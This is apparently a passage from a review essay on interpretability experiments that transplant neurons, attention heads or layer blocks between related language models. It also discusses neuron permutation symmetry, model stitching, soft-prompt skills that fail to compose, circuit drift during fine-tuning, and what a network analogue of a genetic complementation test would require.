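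They first found a direction in the residual stream that represents an instruction, such as writing in capital letters. They then calculated a recovery fraction for each transplant, using similarity to that direction as the score.

For the capital-letters instruction in Llama 3.2 3B, patching activations identified mainly heads in the middle layers, whereas patching weights identified mainly neurons in the early layers. Ablating the heads did severe damage, but restoring them in the base model recovered little, and restoring a group of early neurons recovered much more. Sun and colleagues infer that the early neurons start the signal and the middle heads collect and route it.

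This is closer to moving a gene, but a large group of neurons carries the skill. No early neuron accounted for the behaviour by itself, and in one test the researchers transplanted 2,000 neurons at once. The groups were partly specific, since the transplanted neurons usually helped most with the instruction they were selected for.

The comparison between heads and neurons is also uneven. Sun and colleagues copied all of each neuron's weights but only each head's query and output matrices, because heads in some models share the key and value matrices. This could make heads look less important than they are. Testing every neuron exactly was too slow for routine use, so they screened neurons with a gradient estimate. The estimate's top 1,000 neurons matched the exact test's in 80% of cases in the 3-billion-parameter model, but in only 49% in the 13-billion-parameter one.

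In *Beyond Learning*, Yoon, Yoo and colleagues (2026) copied whole weight matrices between Phi-3-mini and its successor, Phi-3.5-mini, and tested the hybrids on 50 mathematics problems. Their largest reported recovery for this pair, 300%, came when the models could write only 32 tokens. The recipient solved three problems, the donor four and the hybrid six. With so few right answers, and with the result chosen as the best of five transplant sizes, the apparent improvement could easily be luck.

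### Grafting halves of a network

In *Deneb-Vritra*, Khan, P and Shaik (2026) grafted larger pieces between versions of Laya, a 28-layer model. Laya chooses among options that each have a name and a description, and it tends to follow the name even when the description contradicts it. To measure this shortcut, they moved each name to another option's description and counted how often the model chose the option with the right name.

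Ordinary fine-tuning left the shortcut in place, but fine-tuning on examples with altered names largely removed it. Khan and colleagues copied parts of the model trained with altered names into the ordinarily fine-tuned one. They repeated this with a second pair of models, trained without the two sets of options used in the test.

| Part copied | Shortcut rate, main pair | Shortcut rate, second pair |
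|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 66.9% |
| Layers 0–13 | 35.0% | 58.1% |
| Layers 14–27 | 35.6% | 48.1% |
| Final scoring layers | 75.0% | 66.2% |
| Everything | 14.4% | 25.0% |

In the main pair, either half of the donor network alone gave about two-thirds of the full reduction, so the effects of the two halves overlap. In the second pair, the lower half gave 21% of the full reduction and the upper half 45%, so about a third of it appeared only when both halves came from the donor. Each rate comes from 160 questions, so the difference between the pairs is somewhat uncertain.

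A gene that worked independently of its neighbours would show neither pattern. Khan and colleagues warn that training adjusted the two halves together, so the grafts do not show that the repair lies in one half alone. Before the experiment, they predicted in writing that the lower half would give less than 30% of the reduction, but this was wrong for the main pair.

### Why shared ancestry matters

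All these transplants used models with a common ancestor or, in the case of Phi, a closely related predecessor. Training adjusts all of a network's weights together, so each part comes to fit the signals its neighbours happen to use. The same direction in the residual stream can therefore mean different things in two networks, whereas ornithine is the same molecule in every strain of mould.

The order of the neurons is also arbitrary. Suppose two small networks both return their input x unchanged. In the first, neuron 1 computes ReLU(x), neuron 2 computes ReLU(−x), and the output is neuron 1 minus neuron 2. The second network has the same neurons in the opposite order, so its output is neuron 2 minus neuron 1.

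| Network | Output for x = 3 | Output for x = −3 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 3 | −3 |
| Second | 3 | −3 |
| First, with neuron 1 copied from the second | 0 | −6 |
| Average of the two networks' weights | 0 | 0 |

The transplanted neuron works correctly, and the experimenter copied both its input and output weights. The hybrid fails because it has two copies of one neuron and none of the other.

In general, if P is a matrix that reorders the neurons, then

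W₂ ReLU(W₁x) = (W₂Pᵀ) ReLU(PW₁x)

The two sides have different weights but always give the same output. A layer with n neurons has n! possible orders, a number with more than 9,000 digits for one of GPT-2 small's MLP layers. Attention heads within a layer can also swap places if all their weights move with them.

There is no reason to expect matching neurons to be in the same positions in two networks trained from separate random starts. Fine-tuning starts from a trained model's weights and usually changes them only modestly, so each neuron tends to keep a similar role. Before transplanting parts between unrelated networks, an experimenter can try to match neurons by their responses to the same inputs, but a good match may not exist if the networks divide the computation differently.

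### Model stitching

Model stitching compares networks without requiring their neurons to match. The experimenter takes the early layers of network A and the later layers of network B, freezes both, and trains a small connecting layer between them. The connecting layer is often linear, so it can reorder, rescale or mix the values from A. In the example above, it would only have to swap the two neurons.

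If the stitched network performs well, A's state contains the information that B's later layers use, in a form that the connecting layer can translate. The experimenter should compare this with stitching B to an untrained network, because random layers also preserve information about the input. A very flexible connecting layer could do part of the computation, so a simple one gives stronger evidence.

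A stitched network can perform well even if A and B take different steps to reach the point where they are joined. Suppose that at this point A already represents the answer, "Rome", while B would normally still represent the Colosseum. The connecting layer could learn to turn A's "Rome" into a state that makes B output "Rome", bypassing B's own lookup. Stitching also transfers a whole state, so it cannot show that any one component would work on its own in another network.

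### Learned skills that work only with familiar partners

A more direct test is to replace one part with another that does the same job. *When Skills Fail to Compose* (2026) did this with soft prompts, which are blocks of learned vectors placed before the input of a frozen model. Each block makes the model perform one operation, such as shifting a number's digits left or swapping neighbouring digits.

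Blocks that worked well alone rarely worked in pairs. With blocks A and B in the same prompt, the model should apply A and then B, but no model tested averaged above 7.6% accuracy. Applying A in one run and passing its output to B in another gave 88.2% to 100% accuracy.

Researchers retrained blocks alongside frozen partner blocks on two Qwen models, which raised the median accuracy of the pairs to 98.0% and 95.3%. Then they replaced the partners with blocks that had learned the same operations from different examples. Accuracy fell to 12.7% and 0.5%, although every replacement was at least 90% accurate alone. The blocks were not interchangeable even though they had started training from the same values.

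Of these experiments, this one gives the clearest evidence against separate inheritance. The genetic equivalent would be a gene that worked only with the particular copy of another gene it had developed alongside. But the researchers added this test after seeing earlier results, and soft prompts are inputs to a model rather than components inside it.

They also tried to repair the failing pairs by copying an internal state from a run of the same model in which A worked into the failing run. They copied it at one layer, at the input digits, the equals sign or both. In the table, a case is one pair of blocks from one training run.

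| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Transplant at the best site for each case, three smaller models | 19 of 30 cases gained at least 10 points |
| The same 19 cases, compared with a state from a run with the wrong first skill | 18 beat this control by at least 10 points |
| Transplant at the best site for each case, 7B model | 0 of 2 cases restored |
| Transplant at one fixed site per model | 7 of 39 cases beat every control |
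| Ablating the values that best revealed skill A at the equals sign | A still worked alone in 32 of 32 cases |
| Blocking attention to B in early layers | 0 of 22 cases restored |

(The fixed-site test measured only the logits for the first digit, so its count is not directly comparable with the 19 restored cases.)

The wrong-skill control makes it unlikely that an arbitrary disturbance would have repaired the pairs. But in 12 of the 19 restored cases, the saved state came from a run whose answer already determined the correct one, such as an answer that only needed each digit inverted. These transplants may have supplied a nearly finished answer. None of the tests identified a site that explains why the pairs fail.

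### Whether circuits stay in place during training

A transplant between a model and its fine-tuned version is easier to interpret if each component keeps its role during training. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating by Old Maps*, tested this by tracking circuits in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B through fine-tuning. They measured how far a circuit had moved by adding up the changes in the effect of every connection:

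circuit distance = sum of |effect after training − effect before training|

Circuits moved substantially, even for a task on which the model was already more than 85% accurate. Attention parts consistently moved more than MLP parts. For example, when the researchers trained Mistral 7B to forget biological knowledge, the distance was 0.84 for attention and 0.57 for MLPs.

Some of this movement may come from the measurement. When Chen and colleagues repeated the search on different samples of the same data, the rankings of attention connections correlated at 0.78, compared with 0.96 for MLP connections. A less repeatable circuit will appear to move more even if the mechanism stays the same.

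They also tested whether the original circuit helps in choosing which components to train. On arithmetic, training only the 800 components identified beforehand worked no better than training 800 random ones with the same mix of attention and MLP parts. Both worked better than training everything, probably because they changed fewer weights. Choosing the components from a circuit found after ordinary fine-tuning did better, which suggests that the original circuit missed some parts that training would later use.

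These results are compatible with the stable circuit that Prakash and colleagues found. The 72 original heads still worked in their arithmetic-trained models, but the circuit also gained other heads, which increases circuit distance. Their models were also trained on arithmetic instead of the entity-tracking task.

Laya shows the same mixture of stability and change. In all five versions that Khan and colleagues examined, the model collected information from the option names mainly in layers 14 to 19. But the effects of individual heads correlated at only 0.51 between the released model and its ordinary fine-tuned version.

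Training with altered names did not remove the old route from the names either. When Khan and colleagues blocked attention to the descriptions in layers 14 to 17 of the model trained that way, its shortcut rate rose from 11.2% to 55.9%. The old route still worked, but the one from the descriptions normally outweighed it.

### What a complementation test would require

None of these experiments is a complementation test, which in the mould joins two mutants with the same growth requirement. In the transplants between models, the donor was usually already better at the task. The Phi hybrid that beat both its parents is a possible exception, but its result depends on two or three questions.

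A network version of this test would need two models that had lost the same ability. The experimenter would build hybrids that take some components from one model and the rest from the other. At least one hybrid should regain the ability if the losses were in different components, but none should if both models had lost the same component.

The test is trivial if the experimenter created both losses by ablating copies of the same model. Suppose one copy of GPT-2 small lacks head 9.6 and another lacks head 9.9. Moving head 9.6 from the second copy into the first rebuilds the original model. The test is informative only when the locations of the losses are unknown, for example when two copies lost the ability during separate fine-tuning.

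A failed hybrid could mean either that both models had lost the same component or that their parts no longer fit together. To measure the damage from grafting itself, the experimenter would need to make the same grafts between models that still have the ability and have had similar amounts of fine-tuning. A successful hybrid could also be misleading. If both losses were spread thinly over the same layers, the hybrid would inherit only part of each, and the ability might return even though no component was intact. Networks built from separable units would be a better place to start, because the experimenter could confine each loss to one unit.
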